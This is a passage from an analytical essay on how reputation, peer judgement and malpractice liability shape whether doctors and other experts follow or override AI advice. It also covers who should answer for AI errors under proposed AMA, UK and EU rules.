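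Weitzner's model also requires some workers to be better than the algorithm, since otherwise an override would not suggest skill. He points to the minority of bail judges whose overrides beat the algorithm. He considers the other judges' poor overrides consistent with his model, but accepts that some of those judges may just have made mistakes. He also accepts that people sometimes avoid algorithms even when using them would not obviously hurt their reputation, such as when they invest their own money.

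The worker in the model cares only about his reputation. A doctor who also cares about her patient would need a stronger reason to override advice she believed was right. The manager has few good ways to solve the problem. She could promise not to look at the algorithm's forecasts, but she would be tempted to look anyway to learn who was skilled. She could guarantee workers' pay regardless of their results, but this might attract mainly unskilled workers.

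### What workers do when others can see their reliance on AI

Almog tested whether worrying about how others see them makes workers use AI less. In July 2025, he hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, a worker gave an answer and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time.

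The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the rate, based partly on a score from a human resources (HR) specialist. A third of the workers learned that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The rest learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had been instructed to judge how accurate the workers would be at the same task with the same kind of help, so using the AI well should have counted in their favour.

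| | Reliance on AI hidden | Reliance on AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (when it differed from theirs) | 64% | 56% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance was visible rejected more of the AI's advice and made more mistakes. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the small difference in the accuracy of those answers could easily be due to chance. They did not choose more carefully which recommendations to reject. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden, those workers' average gain from using the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3-point gain of the workers whose reliance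 was visible.

In one version of the visible condition, Almog also told workers that the specialist knew they all had strong records on the platform, but this made no difference. Some workers said afterwards that their strong records raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

After the task, workers chose one of three compliments for their public feedback. Some had learned that the feedback would also show whether they used the AI more than average, and 25.8% of them chose "confidence in your own judgment". Among the rest, whose reliance was hidden, 11.9% chose it. Almog concludes that workers fear that heavy reliance will make them look unsure of themselves. But he had reminded the workers whose reliance would be shown that heavy reliance might worry future employers, which may explain part of the difference.

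Workers seem to have been right to expect a penalty for relying on AI, at least from people like themselves. Almog asked 93 of those who returned for the second job to score other workers' profiles. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while each extra percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than giving one wrong answer. The raters may have partly been making a reasonable guess about skill, because a worker who reaches the same accuracy with less help is probably better at the task alone. But raters were paid more if the worker they were matched with did well on another task with AI help, so skill without AI should have mattered little.

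The experiment supports Weitzner's general idea that people reject good advice to protect their reputation, but not his exact explanation. No freelancer was more accurate than the AI before seeing its advice, so overriding it could not show that a worker belonged to a group that outperformed it. Freelancers sorting blurred images also have less expertise to defend than doctors, and nobody suffers if they are wrong.

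### How clinicians rate colleagues who use AI

Doctors have some reason to worry about what their colleagues will think of them for using AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 practising clinicians to read one of three descriptions of a physician and rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

| How the physician used generative AI | Average rating for clinical skill |
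|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 |
| As the main tool for making decisions | 3.79 |

The low rating for the physician who used AI as the main tool could reflect a sensible concern about relying on it too much. That concern explains less well why the physician who used AI only to verify a decision still lost almost a full point. The participants also acknowledged that AI was useful for improving accuracy. They viewed it more favourably when an institution had customised it for its own use, so a hospital that adopts an official system might reduce the stigma.

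The pattern also appears outside medicine. *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* (Shein, 2025) reports on a Duke University study in which people saw colleagues who used AI as less competent and less motivated. These studies measured opinions, so they show that using AI could hurt a doctor's reputation, but not that she would reject good advice to protect it. Almog's experiment measured behavior, but its participants were not doctors.

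### Skilled experts who refuse a decision aid

When experts choose whether to adopt an AI, customers may draw conclusions from that choice. This matters most in markets for credence goods, such as medical care and car repairs, where customers find it hard to judge what they need or how good the service was. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, created a small market of this kind with online participants.

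Each group had three experts and three customers. One expert had high ability and diagnosed a customer's problem correctly 75% of the time, while the other two had low ability and were right 50% of the time. Customers could recognise each expert from one round to the next but never learned anyone's ability. After ten rounds, the experts could start paying to raise their accuracy to as much as 90%, and the cost was added to their prices. In some groups, they could buy a decision aid that they were free to ignore, while in the others they could pay to improve their own skill. Customers could see who had paid.

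In the first round the decision aid was available, 84% of low-ability experts rented it, compared with 56% of high-ability experts. High-ability experts had less to gain from the aid, but that alone does not explain the difference. They also had less to gain from improving their skill, yet they were about as likely as low-ability experts to pay for that. Erlei and Meub argue that some high-ability experts refused the aid to show that they did not need it.

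A second experiment supports this explanation. When the market continued for another 15 rounds after the aid appeared, 90% of low-ability experts rented it at first, compared with 52% of high-ability experts. When the market ended after one more round, the figures were 79% and 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the longer market, the difference came almost entirely from high-ability experts who believed customers would see renting the aid as a sign of low ability.

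About half of the customers thought that an expert who rented the aid was more likely to have high ability, and only about a third thought the opposite. Some experts may therefore have turned down the aid to avoid a judgement that most of their customers would not have made. But Erlei and Meub asked about these beliefs at the end of the experiment, so earlier events in it could have influenced the answers.

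Refusing the aid did not necessarily harm customers. In the first experiment, a customer who knew that an honest expert had high ability could expect to do equally well with or without the aid, because the extra accuracy was worth no more than the increase in price. The harm would be greater if low-ability experts copied high-ability ones by refusing the aid, as unskilled workers do in Weitzner's model.

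### The risk of following unusual advice

The law can discourage a doctor from following an AI even if her colleagues would approve. A patient who sues for negligence usually has to show that the doctor caused an injury by failing to meet the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines what this means for a doctor whose AI recommends something unusual, such as a much higher dose of a drug than normal.

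| | The AI's unusual advice is right | The AI's unusual advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the advice | Patient does better, so there is nothing to sue over | Patient is harmed, and the doctor may be liable for departing from the standard of care |
| Doctor gives the usual treatment | Patient misses a better treatment, but the doctor has met the standard of care | Patient avoids the harm, so there is nothing to sue over |

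The doctor risks liability only if she follows the advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that the safest way for her to use AI is to confirm decisions she would have made anyway. But an AI that only confirms ordinary decisions cannot improve them. Patients who would have benefited from unusual treatment lose out, and they may never find out. Price, Gerke and Cohen also point out that the standard of care can change. If most competent doctors come to rely on an AI for a certain decision, ignoring it could become the greater legal risk.

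Jurors may be more tolerant of unusual treatment than this analysis suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or unusual care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not similarly protect the physician.

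If real jurors think the same way, doctors have less reason to reject unusual advice than the legal rule implies. But many claims never reach a jury, and lawyers and insurers may advise doctors according to the rule. The more recent mock-juror experiment in *NEJM AI* suggests there is no general penalty for agreeing with an AI that turns out to be wrong, but the AI in it did not recommend unusual treatment. Neither experiment measured whether fear of liability makes doctors reject good advice.

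### When the same expert conforms and when she rejects

The same expert can face pressure both to follow an AI and to reject it. Which pressure is stronger depends on how other people will react to each of the four possible results. The percentages in the table are the manager's equilibrium beliefs in Weitzner's model.

| | Expert was right | Expert was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | Some credit, but the AI would have been right without her (55%) | Her manager may think she adds nothing (14%). A court may be no harsher than if she had no AI, unless the advice was unusual |
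| Disagreed with the AI | The most credit, because she saw what the AI missed (69%) | Her manager may respect her independence (27%), but a jury may blame her heavily for ignoring a warning |

Managers and jurors may therefore judge the same mistake differently. A manager assessing an employee's skill may be harder on an error she made by following the AI's advice, while a juror who sees an injured patient may be harder on an error made by overriding it.

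Suppose the percentages are points that the expert wants to maximise. If the AI is right, she loses 28 points by disagreeing with it (55 − 27). If the AI is wrong, she gains 55 points by disagreeing (69 − 14). She should therefore override the AI whenever she thinks her own answer has more than about a one-in-three chance of being right. If wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly following it are equally harmful, she should override it only when that chance is above 50%.

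Now suppose a lawsuit would cost her another 60 points (an invented figure).

| Who is judging her | She overrides the AI if her chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Only a manager who wants to know how skilled she is | 34% |
| The manager, and a court that punishes errors made against the AI's warning | 62% |
| The manager, and a court that punishes errors made by following unusual advice | 20% |

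If the expert thinks she has a 40% chance of being right, she will follow the AI's warning but reject its unusual advice, even though she should follow both. If she thinks she has a 55% chance of being right, she will still follow the warning, against her own judgement.

Making an expert's use of AI visible can therefore have opposite effects, depending on what others can see. Almog's freelancers followed the AI less when an evaluator could see how often they relied on it. The radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment tended to follow the AI's errors more when they thought its results would stay in the patient's file. The evaluator would see how often the freelancers relied on the AI overall, but not the advice behind any particular mistake. A patient's lawyer, however, could use the file to show that a radiologist had ignored a specific warning.

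The two groups also differed in their work, their training and what they had to lose, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would give the same radiologists the same AI and vary what others can see of its advice and their response to it. If the table is right, the radiologists should reject more of the AI's advice when their department head gets a monthly report of how often each of them agrees with it, and less when the hospital keeps each recommendation in the patient's file. Radiologists at a hospital that did both could reject the AI on routine scans, where a mistake is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, and follow it on scans where a mistake would be most dangerous, even when they have good reason to disagree.

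## Should responsibility follow control?

A radiologist under these conflicting pressures answers for the effects of other people's choices, such as where to set the alert threshold and what to keep in the patient's file. One remedy would be to make whoever controls an outcome answer for it. *Taming Artificial Intelligence* (Grote and colleagues, *Academy of Management Review*, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of control–accountability alignment.

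### How the argument works

The theory assumes that control enables people to prevent harm and that accountability motivates them to do so. Harm therefore becomes more likely when one person has control and another is accountable, because the accountable person can't prevent it and the person in control has less reason to.

Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 head scans a year with an AI and could schedule a second reading of each one for $5, or $50,000 a year. The second readings would prevent one $1 million injury every five years, saving an average of $200,000 a year (all figures are invented). The radiologist cannot schedule the second readings. If she or her insurer pays for the injuries, the hospital saves $50,000 a year by not scheduling them. If the hospital pays for the injuries, it saves a net $150,000 a year by scheduling them.

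Grote and colleagues cite earlier research that fits the theory. Hall and others (2006) found that accountability causes less stress for people who have more control over their own work. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) discuss evidence that accountability reduces biases in people's decisions only if they understand those biases. For example, seeing a flag before reading a scan can narrow a radiologist's attention. If she doesn't realise this, being accountable for her reading may not make it any better.

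The premise about motives is less secure, because accountability gives people a reason to avoid blame, and avoiding blame doesn't always avoid harm. The doctor in the earlier example who tested flagged patients with a 7% risk had full control over her decision and full accountability for it, but the deviation penalty still led her to the wrong choice. Matching accountability to control won't fix this unless people are also held equally accountable for equally harmful errors.

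### Who answers as a system becomes less predictable

Grote and colleagues argue that who should be held accountable depends partly on the system's capacity for "autonomous adaptivity", roughly how far it can learn and change without human direction. The table simplifies their scheme. Parameters are the numbers inside a system that training adjusts, and a frozen system has stopped learning by the time people use it.

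| Type of system | Who can control the outcome | Who answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Few parameters, and explainable | The user, who makes the final decision | The user |
| Many parameters, but frozen | Mainly the developer, by limiting how people use it | The developer |
| A deep neural network that keeps learning | The developer, but only partly, through testing, monitoring and limits on use | The developer, or the developer's senior managers if developers cannot get enough control |

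Users of a simple system can see what data it uses and how it weighs that data, and they can correct its mistakes, so it is fair to hold them accountable for the outcome. The developer is responsible for making sure the system works properly and gives users the explanations they need. With a more complex system, explanations may no longer give users much control, so accountability for the outcome moves to the developer, who can still make the system more predictable by freezing it once it is accurate enough.

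A system that keeps learning after its release can surprise even the people who built it. Developers can compensate by restricting its use, for example by limiting a face-recognition system to well-lit photos if it was trained only on those. But sometimes senior managers want to release a system that the developers cannot adequately test or monitor. Accountability then moves to the managers, who can pay for more testing or bring in independent overseers.

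Moving accountability upwards closes a loophole. If developers answered only for what they could control, and nobody answered for the rest, a company could reduce its accountability by building something nobody understood. Accountability may also encourage developers to choose technology they can control. Grote and colleagues cite a study by Jain (2023) of teams building chatbots for Amazon's Alexa that had to hold engaging conversations. The teams mostly used scripted rules instead of large language models to keep the conversations socially acceptable.

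The scheme does not fit the head-scan case well. It would make the developer answer for the outcome, because a typical bleed detector has many parameters and is frozen. But the radiologist can control the diagnosis without understanding the detector, because she can look at the scan herself. She has a lot of control over her reading and almost none over the detector's flag. It would make more sense for her to answer for the reading and the developer for the flag than for either to answer for everything.

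A product's place in the scheme can also change. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* notes that the FDA finalised guidance in August 2025 on plans for changing AI-enabled devices after they reach the market. In these plans, companies set out the changes, tests and monitoring in advance. A hospital that assigned responsibility when it bought a detector might therefore need to reconsider that assignment after an update.

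Grote and colleagues present these ideas as propositions for other researchers to test, not as findings. Some of their examples show that the arrangements they recommend are possible. In one, researchers and a public health agency developed a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool together and chose a model that everyone could understand over slightly more accurate but far more complex ones. The example does not show that this choice led to fewer errors. To test the propositions, researchers could take hospitals that use the same bleed detector, have half of them agree to pay for injuries their workflow contributed to, and compare how many bleeds each group missed.

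### Why the nearest person gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains why responsibility often does not follow control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, its human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology.

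One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They misunderstood what was happening and lost control. Grote and colleagues mention the same crash as an example of people becoming the last resort when a system designed to outperform them fails.

The pilots did make mistakes, which is consistent with Elish's argument. She argues that when people concentrate on the last person to make a mistake, they can overlook the decisions that put that person in a difficult position. Case studies can show how this happens, but not how often. The bank and drone experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether the human gets more blame when working with an AI.

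Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* that accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendations can reduce a clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving her legally accountable for the decision. As a heat sink draws heat away from the rest of a machine, a clinician in this position draws liability away from the developer and the hospital, which then have less financial reason to improve the system.

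The comparison exaggerates how much the clinician herself pays. An insurer usually covers the damages, and a hospital that employs her may be liable too. But a claim can still take years and damage her reputation, and neither she nor the insurer can retrain the AI.

In *Calibrating AI Reliance*, an opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) call what this position demands of doctors a "superhuman dilemma". According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, the problem is that doctors are supposed to use AI to reduce errors while also taking responsibility for knowing when to override it. A doctor who cannot tell when the AI is wrong cannot reliably avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance, however careful she is.

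Patil and her co-authors expect the pressure to cause burnout and more mistakes. In an interview for Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil says they are extrapolating to doctors from research on people who constantly second-guess themselves. She also points out that doctors have no control over which systems their hospital buys.

Their remedies would mostly give doctors more control, not less responsibility. Hospitals would track where AI had helped and where it had not, share the results with doctors, and let them practise on simulated cases. According to Medical Economics, a speaker on an AMA panel took a similar position, saying that doctors are ultimately responsible for what happens to their patients and that developers should therefore have to disclose what their tools can and cannot do. Knowing how often the AI's flags are false on her own hospital's scans could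 help a radiologist more than sharing the blame would.

### Objections to matching responsibility with control

Employers often have to pay for mistakes that they did not make and could not have stopped at the time. A hospital, for example, may be liable if one of its radiologists reads a scan carelessly. This seems to break the link between responsibility and control, but it can prevent harm, because a hospital that expects to pay has a reason to check its radiologists' qualifications, limit their workload and schedule second readings.

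The hospital does have indirect control, because it can make a misreading less likely. Liability can therefore follow control if control includes the ability to reduce a risk in advance. But employers' liability has gaps. Many American radiologists work for separate practices, and hospitals are generally less exposed to claims over contractors' mistakes than over employees', even when the hospitals design the contractors' workflow.

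It can also be hard to say who had control. Suppose both the AI and the radiologist miss a bleed, and the patient is injured. The AI's developer trained it on scans from a different kind of scanner than the hospital uses, the hospital set a high threshold for alerts, and the radiologist read the scan in a hurry. Each can say that the others could have prevented the injury.

Grote and colleagues respond that the parties should negotiate control and accountability together, starting when they decide what the system is for and continuing while they use it. The researchers expect even powerful and weak parties to cooperate if everyone shares information and accepts accountability as a common norm. This seems optimistic, since their own examples include Uber, which refused to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers and rate the drivers' work, and a dispute in which Tesla's regulator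 struggled to find out how Autopilot worked.

A simpler approach is to assign responsibility by task instead of dividing responsibility for the outcome. The Pillay Framework, which Becker's Hospital Review describes, makes the developer accountable for the quality of the training data, its performance claims and telling customers about updates. The hospital is responsible for choosing the product, testing it locally and fitting it into the workflow, and the clinician for using it appropriately and checking its output in proportion to the risk. If a court still cannot separate the contributions, some legal systems let the patient collect the full amount from any liable party, so the patient does not have to wait while the parties settle their shares.

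A harder problem is that professionals might give up control to escape responsibility. A radiologist who reported whatever the AI flagged could claim that the AI had made the decision. Similarly, a hospital could let the company set the alert threshold and then deny responsibility for false alerts.

Responsibility should follow the control people had a fair opportunity to use. Drivers who fall asleep have no control at that moment, but they can still be responsible for driving when they knew they were tired. Grote and colleagues propose that users are accountable once the conditions for their control are in place, even if they don't use it. A radiologist with enough time, training and information would be accountable for failing to look at the scan, while one with 20 seconds per scan would have a much better excuse. But someone has to establish whether the opportunity was real, and an employer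 has an interest in claiming that it was. A hospital that does not want its radiologists to decide each case could openly delegate the decisions to the AI and settle in advance whether the AI's maker is responsible for the result.

Another objection is that the professional notices things the AI cannot. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim* argues that software cannot sense hesitation in a patient's voice or feel a rigid abdomen, and that a practitioner who signs off on an AI's wrong conclusion is liable. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society also hold that physicians remain ultimately responsible for making decisions that suit a patient's goals and circumstances.

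This is a good reason for a doctor to answer for what only she can find out, but not for the alert threshold or the training data, which she cannot see. The argument is also weaker for a radiologist, who may never meet the patient. By contrast, Lawton and colleagues argue that doctors who spend their time checking an AI's recommendations are less able to take their patients' preferences into account. Bizcommunity adds that nobody can sue a software program, but a patient may be able to sue the company that made it.

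### What the proposals would change for the radiologist

Few countries have settled these questions in law. In a World Health Organization survey of Europe released in November 2025, only four countries reported having liability standards for errors made by health AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Several organisations have since made proposals, and the European Union is changing its law.

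The effect of each depends on which mistake led to the injury. In the original case, the AI correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed the flag. In the reverse case, both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed.

| Proposal or law | AI found the bleed, radiologist dismissed it | AI and radiologist both missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AMA frameworks, October 2026 | More scrutiny of the hospital's workflow and the company's false alerts | Each party answers for its own part |
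| AMA policy, November 2026 | Radiologist gets protection, so the patient may have to look to the hospital | Company pays instead of the radiologist if the product was defective |
| Extending UK product liability to software | Little change | Patient could claim from the company without proving carelessness |
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce draft | Court examines what each party did | Court examines what each party did |
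| EU Product Liability Directive | Little change, unless the false alerts amount to a defect | Easier claim against the company, but no change to the radiologist's own liability |

The AMA's non-binding framework of 13 October comes closest to the theory of Grote and colleagues. It covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical functions such as triage or diagnosis. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that, under the framework, healthcare providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

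These criteria can point to different parties. The radiologist has authority over the report, the hospital controls the workflow, and the company probably knows most about the AI's errors. All three could have done something to prevent the injury. But if a hospital worked through the criteria before switching on the detector, it would at least have to record who chose the threshold and who was supposed to review it.

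On 29 October, the AMA released a liability framework. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have no control over many aspects of its development and use (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its former president Jesse Ehrenfeld made a more limited point in an interview with TechNation, saying that it "seems misguided" to place all the liability on the end user.

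The policy the AMA adopted on 9 November would protect doctors who decline to use an AI or follow its advice. It would also make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable instead of the physician when a defective AI product harms a patient, as NewsBreak reports. Vesti.ru's *Axios*, a summary of an Axios story, adds that the AMA wants institutions to be liable if they require staff to use AI. Under an earlier AMA policy, described by Nashville Medical News, whoever requires the use of AI should bear all the applicable liability.

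In the original case, this could mean that nobody has to compensate the patient. The AI was right, so the product was probably not defective, and the radiologist would have legal protection for rejecting its advice. The patient might have a claim against the hospital, but only if the hospital required the use of the AI or was careless, such as by scheduling too little time for each scan.

Much depends on how legislators write the protection. They could establish that disagreeing with an AI is not negligent in itself, while leaving the radiologist liable for reading the scan carelessly. That would reduce the deviation penalty without removing her reason to look carefully. If they instead gave immunity to any doctor who declined an AI's advice, rejecting the advice would become her legally safest choice even when the advice was good.

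Releasing the radiologist from liability because the AI was defective would ignore the control she had, since she could have seen the bleed on the scan herself. A missed bleed also does not prove that the AI was defective, because at the low threshold in the earlier example, the AI misses two bleeds out of 40 even when it works as the company promised.

In Britain, the debate is about whether software counts as a product. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. According to Phillips, Medical Protection complained in a June 2026 report that this liability does not cover software in England and Wales. A patient harmed by a missed bleed would have to prove that the software company was negligent, which could be much harder than suing the radiologist.

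The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a draft on AI harms for consultation in 2026 and planned to release the final version in July. In the draft, it took the view that the Act applies to AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but essentially not to stand-alone AI. By that reasoning, the Act would cover a bleed detector built into a CT scanner but not the same detector sold separately, even if the patient's injury were the same. Phillips notes that the law is not entirely settled and that the Law Commission plans to review it.

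The taskforce also emphasised the flexibility of negligence law. A court can ask whether each party owed the patient a duty of care, whether it met the required standard and whether its failure caused the injury. In the original case, the court could find that the radiologist dismissed the flag too quickly and that the hospital should have arranged a second reading. Such a finding would match responsibility to each party's control more closely than a rule that always makes one of them pay. But Phillips points out that nobody can predict the result, because courts have decided so few cases about medical AI.

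The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that companies that embed AI in medical devices count as manufacturers under the directive. A patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the patient may only need to show that it is likely, and the company then has to rebut the claim.

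The directive explicitly makes liability depend partly on control. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after the sale through software updates it controls, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can take on the manufacturer's liability. A hospital that retrained a bleed detector might therefore become liable as a manufacturer, while one that only moved the threshold within the permitted range probably would not. National law, not the directive, determines whether the radiologist was negligent.

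New California laws put more of the responsibility on healthcare providers. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, write that hospitals and clinics, along with developers, will be accountable for how AI behaves in patient care.

### The case against making developers and hospitals pay more

Developers can argue that they do not control how hospitals use their products. Cognizant notes that an AI may perform well in one hospital and worse in another, and that its performance can change as patients and data systems change. It cites a study, independent of the developer, in which the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI for predicting sepsis, missed 67% of patients with the condition. This supports the developers' argument that hospitals need to test products locally, but it also shows why hospitals need developers to be honest about where and how well their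 products work.

Making developers pay could also distort their products. A company that had to pay for every bleed its AI missed, but not for false alerts, would have a strong reason to set a low threshold. In the earlier example, moving from the high threshold to the low one finds six more bleeds per 1,000 scans but adds 72 false alerts. The company would avoid paying for six missed bleeds, while radiologists would spend time on the extra alerts and might start to ignore them.

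A company that has to pay for the injuries its product causes is compensated for the injuries it prevents only through the price it charges. If hospitals won't pay more, the company might withdraw an AI that helps patients overall. Small companies may find it especially hard to survive a large claim. However, having to pay for injuries should discourage companies from selling products that cause more harm than they prevent.

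Hospitals complain instead that they cannot look inside the AI. They may not know what data the company trained it on, and a small hospital may have no staff who could test it properly. If a small hospital had to pay for every AI error, it might buy less AI or make its doctors document every decision in detail, leaving them less time for patients. Hospitals can also point out that they already pay for many of their employees' mistakes.

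It is unclear how much liability discourages hospitals and doctors from using AI. The WHO survey found that legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to adoption in Europe, and the AMA says that concerns about liability make doctors hesitate. But when TechNation asked Ehrenfeld whether unsettled policy was holding doctors back, he said it was too early to tell. Legal uncertainty is also different from heavy liability. A hospital may prefer a clear rule that makes it pay for certain errors, which it can insure against, to a vague rule that might make it pay for anything.

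Software companies and hospitals can shift the cost of patients' claims between themselves with an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A hospital might promise to pay any claims that patients bring against the company. This can make sense if the hospital controls the risk, for example because it uses the AI on children when the company designed it for adults. The company may also offer a lower price in return, in which case banning the clause could just raise the price.

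The clause does more damage when it covers errors that only the company can prevent. Suppose the company could spend $60,000 to fix a fault that causes $100,000 worth of injuries at a hospital. If the company has to pay for the injuries, it will fix the fault. If the hospital has promised to cover them, the company saves $60,000 by leaving the fault alone. The hospital would pay for the repair if it knew about the fault, but perhaps only the company knows.

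According to Bruce, the AMA's October framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Radiologists have particular reason to worry about these clauses, because the company and the hospital can negotiate the contract without them, and a hospital that has taken on the company's risks may try to recover some of the cost from its doctors or their insurers. A fairer clause would make each party cover the errors it could have prevented, such as a faulty update for the company and a badly chosen threshold for the hospital. Even then, the hospital may struggle to collect from the company. Phillips notes that a supplier may be insolvent or based in another country when something goes wrong, so the hospital would also need to check that the company has enough insurance.

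## Letting the AI decide, and who answers for it

The remedies discussed so far mostly leave a professional with the final say. A hospital could instead let an AI make some decisions without her. She would no longer have to choose between following advice she doubts and risking blame for overruling it, but somebody else would have to answer for the AI's mistakes.

### Would patients do better without a doctor's decision?

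The best-known argument for this kind of delegation appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, reason roughly as follows:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks (gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic diseases), and its lead will probably grow.
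2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. Requiring a doctor to check and correct the AI at these tasks is therefore likely to make care worse.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence for the first premise. Doctors assessed how well the patient's complaint was drawn out in 159 simulated consultations, and rated Google's AMIE system favourably 97% of the time and human doctors 50% of the time. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors given a subset of those cases did so in 15.9%. In 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, although the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

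The second premise rests largely on the 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people alone. The essay also cites a review of 52 clinical studies. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, that review found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

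Emanuel explained the conclusion to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. In 100,000 cases, it would make 100 mistakes. Even a doctor who caught half of them, which would be impressive, would do more harm than good if she also overrode more than 50 of the 99,900 right answers. That is about one in 2,000, and few people are careful enough to stay below that rate.

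The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. As epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes, the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The essay therefore gives a hospital no reason to remove the radiologist from the head-scan case. Its second premise describes past experiments, in which a person usually saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. If another way of dividing the work between people and AI does better, the conclusion doesn't follow.

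Two of the essay's four authors would profit if regulators accepted its argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel, a bioethicist, is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. It also notes that the essay is an opinion piece, although *JAMA*'s press release called it a peer-reviewed study. Prasad, who finds the central claim plausible, responds that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests don't make the evidence wrong, but they are a good reason to check how it was selected.

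### From test cases to patients

Most of the evidence comes from simulated or written cases, in which someone has already gathered only the relevant facts. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. But he doubts that patients can supply those facts. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler that covers much of this dispute.

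Wachter's main evidence is an Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which an AI diagnosed cases much less accurately from descriptions by members of the public than from the written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's symptoms. One participant turned "the worst headache of their life" into a "bad headache", which a patient in that much pain would be unlikely to do. Their criticism of the experiment is fair, but it doesn't show that real patients know which of their symptoms matter.

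Emanuel and Baker-Butler have better evidence in a study of 461 real patient visits by Zeltzer and colleagues. An AI interviewed each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, then a doctor with access to its recommendations saw the patient. The AI's recommendations were rated better than the doctors' own. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the study covered simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The doctors who rated the recommendations were also not blinded. The study therefore supports letting an AI decide straightforward cases more than it supports letting an AI decide every case.

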